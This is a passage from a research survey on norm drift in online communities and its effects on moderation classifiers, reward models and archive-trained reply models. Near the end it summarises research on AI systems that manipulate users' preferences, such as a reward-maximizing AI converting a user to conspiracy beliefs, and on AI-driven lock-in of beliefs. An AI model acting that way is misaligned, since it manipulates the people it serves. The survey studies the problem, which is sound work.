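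Evidence from outside the laboratory is weaker. Gao, Wang and Thai (2023), in *Investigating the Dynamics of Social Norm Emergence within Online Communities*, tracked tweets about the side effects of COVID-19 vaccines in 100 Twitter communities from May 2020 to April 2021. They found periods of two to four months in which acceptance of vaccination rose quickly, which were longer in larger communities. But they identified tipping by the speed of the increase and didn't show that a committed minority had caused it. News about the vaccines could have changed many people's minds at once. They also studied beliefs about vaccination rather than expectations about how to post.

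### When the newcomers prevailed

Voat, a loosely moderated Reddit clone, received waves of users after Reddit banned communities devoted to harassment, conspiracy theories and Donald Trump. In *Reddit Deplatforming and Toxicity Dynamics on Generalist Voat Communities*, Tomašević, Vranić and colleagues (2025) studied six of Voat's general-interest communities, such as those for funny posts, gaming and technology. Newcomers made up 60% to 80% of active users in most periods. Average toxicity doubled, even though only 2% to 6% of newcomers became central to the communities, meaning they had as many connections as the best-connected tenth of existing users.

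Tomašević and colleagues conclude that the newcomers changed the communities through sheer volume. Until 2018, newcomers and existing users mostly replied within their own groups. They call this phase a "hostile takeover" and say that toxic norms sustained themselves afterward.

They counted everyone who had arrived since the most recent major ban as a newcomer, so a person who joined in December 2016 was still a newcomer in August 2018 but became an existing user after the next ban. This relabelling could explain part of the apparent mixing between the two groups from late 2018, because many of the "existing" users by then had arrived in the earlier waves.

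The average toxicity figure gives each active user equal weight, so it could double without any individual becoming more toxic. The number of regularly active existing users fell from about 800 in 2015 to about 200 in 2020, so turnover could account for much of the change. Whatever the cause, someone posting a joke on Voat in 2019 had a different audience than before.

Voat and the default subreddits both grew enormously, so the size of the surge alone doesn't explain their different outcomes. Many of Voat's newcomers came from communities with strong habits of their own, which made them more like Centola's confederates than like people who had just opened a Reddit account. Unlike the default subreddits, Voat also had little moderation to stop those habits from spreading.

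Established members can change too, even if the newcomers don't stay. *Effects of Algorithmic Visibility on Conspiracy Communities* (2025) examined r/conspiracy after Jeffrey Epstein's death, when Reddit's homepage featured the subreddit. Its core users became less toxic immediately and remained so for the rest of the five-month study. Most newcomers left or never adopted the core users' language. The study suggests that core users may have moderated their style for a larger audience, although stricter enforcement could also explain the drop.

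### AI-written contributions

In 2026, open-source programmers began using the phrase for a different kind of surge. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) describes how AI lets people produce code, bug reports and security reports in seconds, while project maintainers still need just as long to review them. GitHub, which hosts many of these projects, says that most contributors act in good faith, but the maintainers' problem is the volume of low-quality work.

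Some projects have responded by restricting who can contribute. The curl project, which maintains a data transfer program, stopped paying for reports of security flaws after AI-generated reports multiplied, each taking hours to check. Ghostty is moving to contributions by invitation, with a discussion required before anyone submits code. GitHub now lets maintainers limit proposed code changes to existing collaborators or turn them off. Another project, Vouch, requires trusted maintainers to vouch for newcomers before they can contribute.

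These measures mostly reduce arrivals instead of teaching people the norms. That may be reasonable, because AI weakens the process that mattered most in political subreddits. GitHub explains that in the days of mailing lists, contributors had to subscribe, read other people's messages and learn the project's conventions before they could submit anything. Someone who asks an AI system to write a contribution can skip these steps. One person can also send dozens of contributions, so counting new members would understate the surge.

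Correction may also be less effective. A student who learns a convention from a maintainer can follow it next time, but if the mistake came from an AI system, another user of that system may submit it again the next day. These systems can read a project's contribution guide in seconds, though, so their users could avoid many mistakes by supplying it.

The evidence so far consists mostly of maintainers' accounts. Technology Decisions' *AI slop and the Aussie devs fighting to maintain open source* reports similar complaints from Australia, and LeadDev's *Open source has a big AI slop problem* (2026) describes projects rethinking their rules for dealing with contributors. GitHub gives no figures for how many contributions are AI-written or how many contributions maintainers reject. The new restrictions show that review has become a serious burden, but not whether AI-written work has changed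 what maintainers consider acceptable.

### What a surge leaves in the archive

During a surge, votes can reverse even if nobody changes their mind. In the earlier example, arrivals rose from 1,000 to 10,000 a month. Suppose that established members prefer a sober reply to a jokey one 80% of the time, while people in their first month prefer it only 30% of the time and then adopt the established view. If everyone votes equally often, the sober reply's share of the vote changes as follows:

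| Month | New members' share | Votes for the sober reply |
|---|---|---|
| Before the surge | 20% | 70% |
| First month | 71% | 44% |
| Second month | 47% | 56% |
| Sixth month | 26% | 67% |

A developer who builds preference pairs from the first month's totals would mark the jokey reply as preferred. A month later, the developer would correctly mark the sober reply as preferred. The first month would also supply nearly three times as many votes as a month before the surge, because the community has 14,000 active members instead of 5,000. Retraining on the newest data is therefore riskiest when a developer has the most new data. Over the whole first year, the sober reply would receive about 66% of the votes, so waiting would remove most of the problem.

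If newcomers kept their original preferences, jokey replies would keep winning, and a model trained on the old archive would be out of date. In the first month, the votes look the same whether newcomers will keep those preferences or adopt the community's norms. Even a recovery in average scores can't show which is happening, as the default subreddits illustrate, because newcomers may be upvoting what they already like.

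Since Reddit publishes only vote totals, developers can't remove the newcomers' votes. They can estimate how unsettled a month was from the share of comments by people who had never commented in the community before. They can also compare votes with moderators' removals, since the same moderators may apply the same standard throughout a surge. If votes shift while removals stay the same, waiting before retraining would be sensible. On r/science, for example, moderators were removing about half of newcomers' comments, so heavy newcomer activity did not mean that the community had accepted it.

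Moderators' decisions may also reveal norms that are barely visible in votes. Among the comments that moderators left up in political subreddits, Rajadesingan and colleagues found almost no correlation between toxicity and score (0.028, where 1 is a perfect correlation). Combining many subreddits could hide opposite patterns in civil and toxic ones, but the result suggests that a model may not learn how civil to be from votes alone.

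A surge also makes it harder to tell why a community ignored or rejected a contribution. On the default subreddits, comments concentrated on a smaller share of posts, so more posts probably went unnoticed. In open-source projects, a maintainer with too many submissions may close a good one without reading it properly. Developers who treat ignored posts and closed submissions as violations of the norms would train their model to avoid work that the community might have welcomed in a quieter month.

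## Testing models on decisions made after their training data

If a community's norms can shift within months, a model trained on last year's decisions should make more mistakes on this year's posts. In the clearest test so far, Justen and colleagues compared a model trained only on older comments from the German newspaper with one whose training data also covered the test months.

Their measure, F1, combines precision and recall. Precision ($P$) is the share of flagged comments that moderators had really rejected, and recall ($R$) is the share of rejected comments that the model flagged:

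$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Suppose moderators rejected 80 comments and a model flags 100, including 60 of those 80. Its precision is 0.60, its recall is 0.75 and its F1 is 0.67.

Overall, the model trained on older data had an F1 of 0.590, compared with 0.632 for the one trained on data from the same period. The table shows the results by month.

| Month | F1, older data | F1, same-period data | Recall, older data | Recall, same-period data |
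|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | 0.655 | 0.693 | 0.661 | 0.693 |
| December 2019 | 0.621 | 0.672 | 0.653 | 0.694 |
| January 2020 | 0.641 | 0.651 | 0.655 | 0.659 |
| February 2020 | 0.593 | 0.636 | 0.622 | 0.651 |
| March 2020 | 0.525 | 0.642 | 0.603 | 0.677 |
| April 2020 | 0.532 | 0.617 | 0.603 | 0.648 |
| May 2020 | 0.537 | 0.624 | 0.613 | 0.665 |
| June 2020 | 0.473 | 0.572 | 0.605 | 0.666 |

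The older model's drop in F1 from 0.655 to 0.473 probably exaggerates how much it aged, because the second model's F1 fell too. Justen and colleagues suggest that the second model's F1 fell because only 32.7% of its training comments came from the test months. But its recall hardly changed, so the mix of accepted and rejected comments in the test may be a better explanation.

The June figures support this. The older model's F1 was lower than both its precision (0.604) and its recall (0.605), which is possible only if the figures are averages, presumably over accepted and rejected comments. If the two kinds had been equally common, that recall would have kept F1 above 0.53. The June test was therefore probably split unevenly between them, which can lower F1 even if a model judges comments as well as before. The gap between the two models is better evidence of ageing, since both were tested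 on the same comments. It was at most 0.05 until February and about 0.09 to 0.12 from March onwards.

### New words or new standards

The newspaper classifiers counted the 3,000 most frequent words and two-word phrases, giving less weight to those that appeared in many comments. They therefore could not use a word that was missing from the training comments. "Corona" appeared 123 times in January and February 2020 and 3,019 times in March and April, when readers also began writing about virologists, compulsory masks and panic buying. This points to virtual drift, because the subjects of the comments changed whether or not the moderators' standards did.

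In a second experiment, Justen and colleagues divided the data into five four-month blocks of 5,007 comments, trained a model on each block and tested it on the others. F1 fell by up to 0.31 when the test comments came later than the training data, but by little or nothing when they came earlier.

Real drift should cause errors in both directions. If moderators in 2020 would have rejected comments that their colleagues accepted in 2018, a model trained on either year's decisions would misjudge some comments from the other year. New vocabulary mainly hurts models trained on earlier comments and tested on later ones, since later comments still contain most of the old words. The small backward losses therefore suggest that the moderators' standards changed little in 20 months. This isn't proof, because nobody judged the same comment at two dates. The moderators could also have become stricter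 only about new subjects, such as the virus, which the earlier comments didn't mention.

The same asymmetry appears in ordinary, unmoderated web text. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small language model on each year's web pages, starting with 2013. Each model best predicted text from years near its own, and its predictions worsened faster on later text than on earlier text. Some of the change came from how the text was collected. In 2017, Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, widened its coverage, and the number of sites in the data doubled or tripled. A developer whose archive changes its collection method could mistake the effect for a change in the community.

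### A year of Stack Exchange questions

A more recent classifier lost accuracy much faster. In *From Competition to Collaboration*, Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat (2026) trained BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, to predict which questions on five Stack Exchange sites would attract many readers. Using questions from late April to late July 2024, they trained it to separate the 40% with the most views from the 40% with the fewest. They then tested it on questions from each of the next 52 weeks.

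Its AUROC began at about 0.76 and ended below 0.45. A version retrained every 13 weeks on all the data so far mostly stayed between 0.65 and 0.70, but rose to about 0.80 in the weeks of retraining. Most of the benefit of fresh data therefore disappeared within 13 weeks.

A score below 0.5 is worse than guessing, so some of the features that marked popular questions in 2024 seem to have marked unpopular ones a year later. If what the classifier learned had only become irrelevant, its score should have been near 0.5.

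It is hard to say how much of this was a change in readers' interests. The paper lists ten Stack Overflow questions with very high view scores, all from May 2025, and ten with very low scores, all from September 2024. Fono and colleagues normalized the view counts, but the scores still seem to depend on when someone asked the question.

Views also don't measure acceptance, as Stack Overflow's cartoon question showed. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how quickly predictions of attention become outdated than about norm drift.

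An earlier test on Reddit, *The future is different* (2022), had a similar result. Pretrained language models (models already trained on large amounts of general text) failed to predict how many comments future posts would receive, even after further training on recent posts. A simpler model that tracked changing topics did better in every subreddit except r/The_Donald. The simpler model's performance fell by about 40% in the worst case and 2% in the best. Changing topics, a form of virtual drift, therefore probably explain much of the problem.

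### Tests of language models as moderators

Several studies report that language models are worse at judging newer posts, but changes in the test data can explain much of the decline. In *Hatevolution*, Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to identify hateful Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022. GPT-4o's F1 on hateful posts fell from 0.762 to 0.603. This did not test GPT-4o on posts written after its training data, which ran until October 2023 and could have covered all six years.

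Hateful posts also became rarer, falling from about 50% of the sample in 2017 to 29% in 2022. These shares are inferred from one of the 20 models, which never labelled any post as hateful, so its score on non-hateful posts depends only on how common they were. Even if GPT-4o had caught the same share of hateful posts and raised false alarms at the same rate in 2022 as in 2017, its F1 would have fallen to about 0.63. The falling share of hateful posts can therefore explain roughly four-fifths of the decline in F1 without any change in language or norms.

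*Watch Your Language* (2023) shows the same problem with removals. When the researchers moved from a balanced test to live comments from 95 subreddits, the precision of their language-model moderators fell from 83% to 6.2%. Most live comments break no rules, so even a low false-alarm rate produces many more false alarms than correct flags. Recall also fell, from 43% to 29%, which the rarity of removals can't explain. Changed norms could have contributed, but so could inconsistent decisions by the human moderators.

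A better test would train a model on older removals and test it on newer ones. *SLM-Mod* (2024), which trained small language models on removals from 15 subreddits, warns that the models may not generalize to newer decisions and leaves the test to future work. *The Language of Approval* (2025), a study of which language earns positive feedback, also recommends analysing data from several years. *Before the Outrage* (Ollagnier, 2025), a review of more than 49 studies on predicting antisocial behaviour, lists temporal drift as a recurring challenge.

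One reason for the gap is a shortage of data. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) still relied on about 2.8 million comments that moderators removed between May 2016 and March 2017, partly to make its findings comparable with earlier work. *The Gray Area* (2026) uses a more promising dataset of five years of moderation logs from 24 subreddits. It also examines how often moderators disagree. A time-split test would need to account for this, because if two moderators often disagree in the same week, some of a model's errors on next year's decisions will not be caused by drift.

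### Meta's 2025 policy and other changes to the rules

On 7 January 2025, Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, loosened its policy on hateful conduct. Among other changes, the new policy let users allege that people are mentally ill or abnormal because of their gender or sexual orientation. *Joint Detection of Constructive Speech, Hate Speech and Agreement in Online Conversations* (2026) describes a wider shift by Meta towards free expression and less moderation, similar to the approach of X (formerly Twitter).

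This is real drift with a known date. Some posts that violated the policy one day were allowed the next, so moderators' existing labels for them became wrong. A classifier trained on those labels would keep flagging such posts. Its developers might not notice, because those flags would count as correct on a test set labelled under the old policy.

No one seems to have published a test of classifiers across that date. Removals alone would be a poor basis for one, since Meta reduced moderation at the same time. A post that stayed up in February 2025 may have been allowed, or it may have broken the rules without Meta acting on it. Labeling one fixed set of posts under both versions of the policy would be better.

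*Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) ran a small test of this kind with an invented policy change. Its test cases included hateful statements about Trump voters, homeless people and furries (fans of animal characters with human traits). In each version, the researchers withdrew protection from one group and relabelled 354 hateful statements about it as non-hateful. Each version had 1,380 cases, so a classifier that followed the old policy perfectly would get 26% of them wrong. The researchers couldn't include OpenAI's moderation service, Llama Guard or Google's Perspective because they couldn't change those systems' protected categories.

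A larger test comes from Xiaohongshu, the company behind the Chinese social network RedNote. For *Case as Judge*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) collected 50,000 posts about antagonism between men and women, and 20 moderators sorted them into four levels of risk. Experts then wrote exemptions, such as one for factual posts about an individual that didn't generalize to a whole gender. The exemptions lowered the risk level of 10,000 posts, although the text of the posts didn't change. The policy change was simulated, but the test isolates real drift, which the newspaper study could not do.

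Lu and colleagues' fine-tuned model, a version of Alibaba's Qwen, fell from 77.2% to 65.1% in average precision and from 76.6% to 65.6% in average recall. We would expect a similar drop from a model that kept giving its old answers. If such a model had been right 77% of the time, changing a fifth of the labels would leave it right about 63% of the time.

The same base model, given the policy in its prompt but no training on the moderators' decisions, lost only about four points. But it started at about 50%, so after the change it was still much less accurate than the outdated model. The study's own system, which compares each post with stored examples, lost less than two points once moderators had updated the examples' labels.

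Changing one rule can also affect how a model applies the others. *Harm is not Universal* (2026) tested four fine-tuned models that moderate images and text according to written guidelines. Adding one type of harm to the guidelines after training changed the models' F1 on other harms by 18% to 29% on average. Three of the four models also detected the new harm noticeably worse than when the guidelines had included it during training. A trained model given a new policy may therefore fail to follow it, or stop applying the unchanged rules correctly.

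### Reward models on later preferences

A reward model scores replies by how much people are likely to prefer them, so tests of reward models are closer to the task of writing replies. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a commercial chatbot whose developers regularly collected new preferences and retrained their reward models. The model whose latest training data was from 18 November 2024 scored 0.619 on the next set of ordinary chat preferences and 0.546 on preferences from interactive chats. Retraining on the new data raised the scores substantially.

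This resembles a time split, but the cause was probably not a change in what people wanted. According to the study, each batch captured relatively distinct patterns, while preference labels remained consistent across periods. The people giving preferences also didn't belong to a single forum with its own norms.

Preference data can also become outdated because the models improve. *StalePO* (2026) describes this problem in machine translation, where companies can't afford to have people correct new translations each time they replace the model. The old corrections start from a weaker model's output, so the new model's translations are often better than the corrected ones in most respects, even though nobody has changed their mind about what makes a good translation. A forum archive could have the same problem. A model trained on the winning replies of 2015 might copy their factual mistakes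 as well as their tone, and members would be right to reject both, so lower approval would not prove that the norms had changed.

### Whether larger pretrained models age more slowly

Pretraining seems to help a little, but not reliably. Justen and colleagues cite an Italian study of abusive tweets in which Florio and colleagues trained models on tweets from 2015 to 2017 and tested them over six months in 2018 and 2019. BERT's F1 fell by 0.227 over those months, compared with 0.284 for a support vector machine, an older kind of classifier. Both drops are large, and the Stack Exchange classifier that ended up worse than guessing was also based on BERT.

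Holzinger and Colletti (2026), in *Drift Happens*, compared model designs for predicting star ratings from Amazon reviews. Pretrained encoders with only a small final layer trained on the reviews generally lost less accuracy over time than models with more layers trained on them. The steadiest model was DeBERTa-v3, whose error rose by 0.043 on future reviews, while the error of recurrent networks, which read a text word by word, rose by up to 0.128.

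However, deteriorating more slowly didn't make these encoders the better choice for future reviews. Their errors started at 0.806 or higher and, even with the smallest increase, would have reached at least 0.849, while the recurrent networks' error on future reviews only reached about 0.824. When sorting scientific papers by subject, the encoders had no advantage in stability, and DeBERTa-v3 was among the models that deteriorated most.

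Evidence on size itself is contradictory:

- *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) found more deterioration in a model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) than in one with 20 million.
- *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* (2023) found a roughly linear decline from year to year at every size it tested.
- *Is Your LLM Outdated?* (2024) found that "mini" versions of models declined more than full-sized ones when predicting later events.
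- In *Harm is not Universal*, adding a harm to the guidelines disrupted the larger model more in both of the families tested.

These studies measure different things, and none of them tests models of several sizes on a community's later decisions. The task may matter more than model size. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (2021) found that performance on two tasks using the same kind of text could deteriorate at different rates. *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* (2021) found no deterioration on some tasks, although retraining on recent data still gave the best results. There is little reason to expect size alone to help with real drift, since even a larger model has no information about a rule change by moderators unless someone provides it.

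Developers therefore have to measure how a model ages on their own community, and recent results are the best guide to future performance. Thomas and colleagues tested 19 open models on 12 dated datasets. Predicting each year's score from the previous year's alone gave an average error about a third lower than using the average of all earlier years. The interval between training and testing also matters. *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models* found that models trained on one month's news did relatively well on the same month in other years. A test exactly 12 months after training could therefore make a model look more durable than it is.

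### The missing test of reply-writing models

No published study seems to have trained a model on a community's archive to write replies and then asked later members to judge those replies. Gerard and Volkova's DGRO experiments had no time split. Wen and colleagues tested recent models against comments from 2020, so their study shows how well such models can imitate a community's past.

Evidence about individual users suggests that writing models could have trouble with change. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested whether 25 models could identify a user's current preferences after a long history of interactions. All 25 did worse on preferences that had changed than on stable ones, by an average of 2.7 percentage points. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, answered 52.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing. When it was wrong, it chose the user's old preference 31.1%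 of the time, slightly more than the roughly 25% expected from random errors. The history contained evidence of the change, which a model trained on an old archive would not have.

A direct test for communities would keep the prompts and replies fixed and change only the judges:

1. Train two copies of the same base model on a community's archive, one on posts up to 2020 and the other on posts up to 2026. Use the same method and the same number of preference pairs for both.
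2. Choose several hundred new prompts whose correct answers are unlikely to change, and save one reply from each model to each prompt.
3. Ask current members which reply suits the community better, without telling them where either came from.
4. Show the same prompts and replies to other members two weeks later, to measure how much judgements vary when almost no time has passed.
5. Repeat the exercise in 2028 with people who are members then, and record when everyone joined.

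If members in 2026 prefer the newer model's replies 58% of the time, the older archive is a disadvantage. That result alone wouldn't show that norms had changed, because the newer archive might contain better answers. If the figure rises to 66% in 2028 for the same replies, the judges have changed. With 1,000 independent judgements in each year, chance could easily move the figure by about four points, but an eight-point rise would be hard to explain that way. Changes on different prompts could also cancel out in the average, so the researchers should check how many individual preferences reverse and compare that with the number that reversed after two weeks.

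Joining dates would help show whether members changed their minds or newcomers replaced them. If members from 2026 give the same answers in 2028 but newcomers disagree with them, the community has changed mainly because its membership has. Comparing veterans and newcomers now would be quicker, but veterans may have changed their minds since they joined, and those who disliked the community's direction may have left.

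Moderators could run a smaller version immediately. The German newspaper's staff could review several hundred comments from 2018 and some from the past month without seeing the original decisions. Their disagreements with last month's decisions would show how inconsistent they normally are. If they disagreed with the 2018 decisions much more often, their standards would probably have changed, provided the old comments still made sense without the news of the day.

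## Asking the same people again, and which date's norms to follow

People often answer the same question differently within days, and a test for norm drift has to allow for that.

In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) showed people pairs of hypothetical patients and asked which patient should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Participants took up to five sessions of 60 pairs each, over as long as two weeks. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers shuffled the order of the features and the position of the patients so that people would not recognize the repeats. The results cover 404 people who completed at least three sessions.

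### Response stability and model stability

Response stability is the share of times a participant gave their usual answer to a repeated pair. Someone who chose the same patient in eight of ten showings has a response stability of 0.8, and the lowest possible value is 0.5. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other.

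Two answers from the same person differ more often than these percentages suggest. If a participant gives their usual answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, any two answers will differ 32% of the time (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8). In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023) asked 16 people to label the same texts twice, two weeks apart. About a quarter of the labels changed, including those for whether a text was offensive. But they chose texts that earlier annotators had disagreed about, so ordinary forum posts would probably produce fewer changes.

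Model stability measures whether a participant's way of deciding stayed the same. Keswani and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to each session's 60 answers and used it to predict that person's choices in 10,000 random pairs. They then compared the predictions from two sessions:

$$MS = \frac{p_{\text{obs}} - p_{\text{exp}}}{1 - p_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $p_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pairs on which the two models agree, and $p_{\text{exp}}$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. If they agree on 80% of pairs and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.6.

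Models fitted to only 60 answers would differ somewhat even if the person never changed. But agreement also fell as the gap between sessions grew (a weak correlation of −0.12), which a constant level of noise would not cause.

### Prediction errors and the reasons for change

The unstable participants' answers were harder to predict. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on each measure, which left 147 people in the stable half on both and 153 in the unstable half on both. A prediction model adapted from DPO had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the unstable group. For GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model that the researchers fine-tuned on the participants' pooled answers, the difference was 5 points.

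Part of this gap follows from how the researchers formed the groups. They sorted people by the same answers they used to train and test the models, and nobody can predict random answers.

The researchers trained a model on one session and tested it on later ones. For the unstable group, models trained on the first, third or fourth session made more errors as the number of questions since that session grew. For the model trained on the second session, the increase fell just short of statistical significance. Some participants may have changed their minds, but they may also have grown tired and answered more carelessly.

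Participants with stable answers relied more and more on the feature they considered most important. They may have worked out what they believed, or they may have tired of weighing eight features, and developers can't tell which from the choices alone. Keswani and colleagues argue that a model should follow the first kind of change and might reasonably ignore the second, so developers need people's reasons as well as their choices.

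### A baseline for noise

Suppose moderators carry out the blind review suggested for the German newspaper and disagree with 20% of the decisions on 400 posts from last month and 28% of those on 400 posts from 2018. Most of the disagreements over the 2018 posts would have occurred even if the standard had not changed, so the 28% rate doesn't show that the standard has changed for 28% of those posts.

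Let $e$ be the normal rate of inconsistency, $c$ the share of old posts for which the standard has really changed, and $d$ the rate of disagreement with the old decisions. If inconsistency is equally common for both kinds of post, then

$$d = c(1-e) + (1-c)e, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c = \frac{d-e}{1-2e}$$

With these numbers, $c$ is 0.08/0.60, or about 13%. That is less than half of the apparent change, but more than the 8 points left after subtracting the baseline, because inconsistency also hides some real changes. The 8-point gap has a margin of error of about 6 points either way from chance alone, so the true share could be from about 4% to 23%. With only 100 posts from each period, the margin would be about 12 points, and the data would be compatible with no change.

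The direction of the reversals is a second check. Noise should move about as many posts from "keep" to "remove" as the other way, while a stricter norm should mostly produce removals. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in research papers, two annotators unknowingly labelled 80 examples twice. The first gave the same label 61 times and the second 67 times. The first annotator changed three labels to "annoying" and four from "annoying", which looks like noise.

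However, the second annotator's overall rate of "annoying" labels rose between two batches labelled on different days, from 5.6% to 10.0% in one group of papers. A baseline from a single afternoon could miss this variation. Very short intervals also let people remember their earlier answers, and Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies in which inconsistency grew as the interval lengthened. A baseline should therefore cover several days and leave enough time for people to forget their answers.

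The check on direction works only if the sample includes both accepted and rejected posts. If moderators review only posts that stayed up, every inconsistent judgement will look like a new removal, and they will seem stricter than in 2018 even if their standards haven't changed. A sample from Stack Overflow's public pages would have this problem, because they leave out deleted questions.

Abercrombie and colleagues suggest another sign of real change. If people agree with one another at each date but disagree with their own earlier answers, their shared values may have shifted, as could happen after a movement such as #MeToo. The idea is sensible, but their two-week experiment was too short to test it.

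A language model used as the judge still needs a baseline. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that two small OpenAI models reversed about 14% of their verdicts when asked to compare the same two responses again. The median question had a reversal rate of only 4% to 6%, but more than a quarter of the questions had rates above 20%. The reversals therefore concentrate on close comparisons, which a small change in norms would also affect first.

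### From two weeks to several years

The kidney results are more useful as a reason to measure a community's own baseline than as an estimate of it. Individual reversals mostly cancel out when thousands of members vote on a post, but not when one moderator decides whether to remove it, so removals need a larger allowance for noise than vote totals do.

Participants also answered alone, about hypothetical patients, whereas forum members read one another's posts, react to news and learn new rules. Keswani and colleagues expect larger changes over longer periods. Surveying the same people again also can't detect change that occurs when newcomers with a different norm replace existing members.

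Another difference is that participants gave their own moral opinions, whereas a norm is a shared expectation. Someone on r/nosleep might find it silly to pretend the stories are true but still recognize every violation of that rule. Judgements about familiar rules may therefore be steadier than opinions about moral choices that most people have never had to make.

### Earlier, later or considered norms

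Even if a community's norm has clearly changed, that doesn't mean a model should adopt the new one. Keswani and colleagues ask whether AI should follow the earlier preference, the later one, an average or something else. An average is the hardest to defend. If a forum used to welcome jokes and now removes them, a model that jokes half the time follows a norm the forum never had.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, compare eight answers for a single person whose preferences change, sometimes because of what an AI system does. Most of the answers add up the value of each step:

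$$U = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

The symbols are:

- $s_t$, the situation at step $t$, and $a_t$, what the AI does then
- $H$, the number of steps that the AI takes into account
- $R_\theta$, the value that the person gives to a step when in state of mind $\theta$

It is hard to decide which $\theta$ to use. In the paper's main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories and values the first one at −100. Seeing it turns him into a believer, and he then values each further one at +100. By the third step the total is positive. An AI that maximizes this total, with each value set by Bob's preferences at the time, will therefore convert him, although he objected at the start.

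| Option | Preferences that count | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Those held at each moment | Rewards the AI for making people easier to please |
| Final | Those held at the end | Ignores every earlier objection, so any successful manipulation counts as good |
| Initial | Those held at the start | Can lock in old preferences, or pursue an ambition that makes people unhappy once they achieve it |
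| Natural shifts | Those people would have developed without the AI | Gives up improvements that the AI could bring, and can still lead to unwanted influence |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, provided the AI doesn't alter how they develop | May leave the AI able to do almost nothing |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking only one step ahead | Still allows quick manipulation such as clickbait, and makes the AI less capable |
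| Privileged | One set chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every set that the person could come to have | May permit only inaction, because every set must find the AI's behaviour at least as good as inaction |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that each option either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious. They suggest the framework could be adapted to changing social norms but leave that for later work.

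A model trained once on an archive is closest to the initial option. Son and colleagues, whose training method gives recent preferences more weight, place the model near both the initial and privileged options. They choose the present as the date that matters, but people who use the model later will still encounter past preferences.

The privileged option includes following norms that survive reflection. Carroll and colleagues' example is coherent extrapolated volition, Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer. Nobody can observe that directly, but a community can get closer to it by discussing a rule and voting on it, as German Wikipedia did with AI-generated text. Such a vote is better evidence than upvotes, because people can accept a norm without endorsing it, but it represents only those who took part.

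### When the newest norm is worse

Always following the latest norm is risky. On Voat, average toxicity doubled as users of banned Reddit forums arrived, so a model retrained on the newest posts would have been up to date but probably more abusive. Keeping the model on the older posts would also have been a problem, because it would have represented many people who had left.

The choice of date matters less for conventions such as answer length, which mainly help members coordinate, so a model has little reason to keep an old one. When a norm concerns whom members may insult, its date is not a good enough reason to follow it. Developers then have to decide what they will let a model write, and they should state that decision openly instead of presenting it as a finding from the data.

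One response is to predict where norms are heading. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that a model that only follows current values tends to reinforce them, including moral mistakes that people have not yet recognized. They trained language models on texts from each of nine centuries to stand in for people of the time. They tested whether another model could follow changing values, predict later ones, or interact with the simulated people without holding back historical change.

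Predicting future values did not reliably work better than following the latest ones. In the task that rewarded closeness to future values, following the latest values with DPO scored 31.7, while extending the recent trend scored at most 31.3. Extending the trend did help with an older training method that uses a separate reward model, raising the best score from 23.3 to 29.5. The researchers call the results exploratory and acknowledge that their historical models reflect past values only to a limited extent.

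Extrapolation would be especially risky on a forum, where trends often reverse. Approval of humour appeared to rise and fall around the 2020 election, and a model trained to expect the trend to continue would have moved further from the norm than one that did not adjust.

### How a model's posts can slow change

An archive-trained model may also affect the norms it is supposed to follow. It posts replies in an old style, members leave some of them up, and those replies enter the archive. The next model then learns from them as if they were evidence of what members want.

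In the earlier example of acceptance density, members switched to a new style after 120 months of replies in an old one. Now suppose that a model writes a share $m$ of all later replies and keeps using the old style. After $t$ months, the archive has $(1-m)t$ months' worth of replies in the new style and $120 + mt$ in the old. They become equal when

$$t = \frac{120}{1-2m}$$

If the model writes a quarter of the replies, the new style takes 20 years to catch up instead of 10, and at 40% it takes 50 years. At half or more, the new style never catches up, even though every human member has adopted it.

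The calculation assumes that the model's replies stay up. The loop breaks if members consistently remove them. A developer can also exclude the model's own posts from later training, but not AI-written posts from elsewhere that moderators didn't recognize.

Excluding posts also doesn't undo their effect on readers. Newcomers seem to learn a community's tone mostly by reading, and a model that posts often would supply much of what they read. If they adopt its style, their own posts will seem to confirm the old norm. In discussing Bob, Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that retraining may not help once an AI has influenced someone, because that person may sincerely ask for more of the same.

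Individual incentives could add to the problem. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which writers adapt to a shared language model that may also learn from their text. Writers can each have good reason to conform and still conform more than is good for the group, because they don't consider how much others benefit from their distinctiveness. On a forum, fewer people would then try unusual replies that might start a new norm.

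### What researchers simulated and observed

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of loop with a mathematical model, a simulation and records of real conversations. They define lock-in as a state in which some beliefs become dominant and persistent while alternatives fade.

In the mathematical model, users try to estimate an unknown quantity. An AI combines their beliefs and reports the result back to them. Users treat the report as independent evidence, although it already contains their own beliefs, so they count those beliefs twice. The group becomes confident in a wrong answer when

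$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

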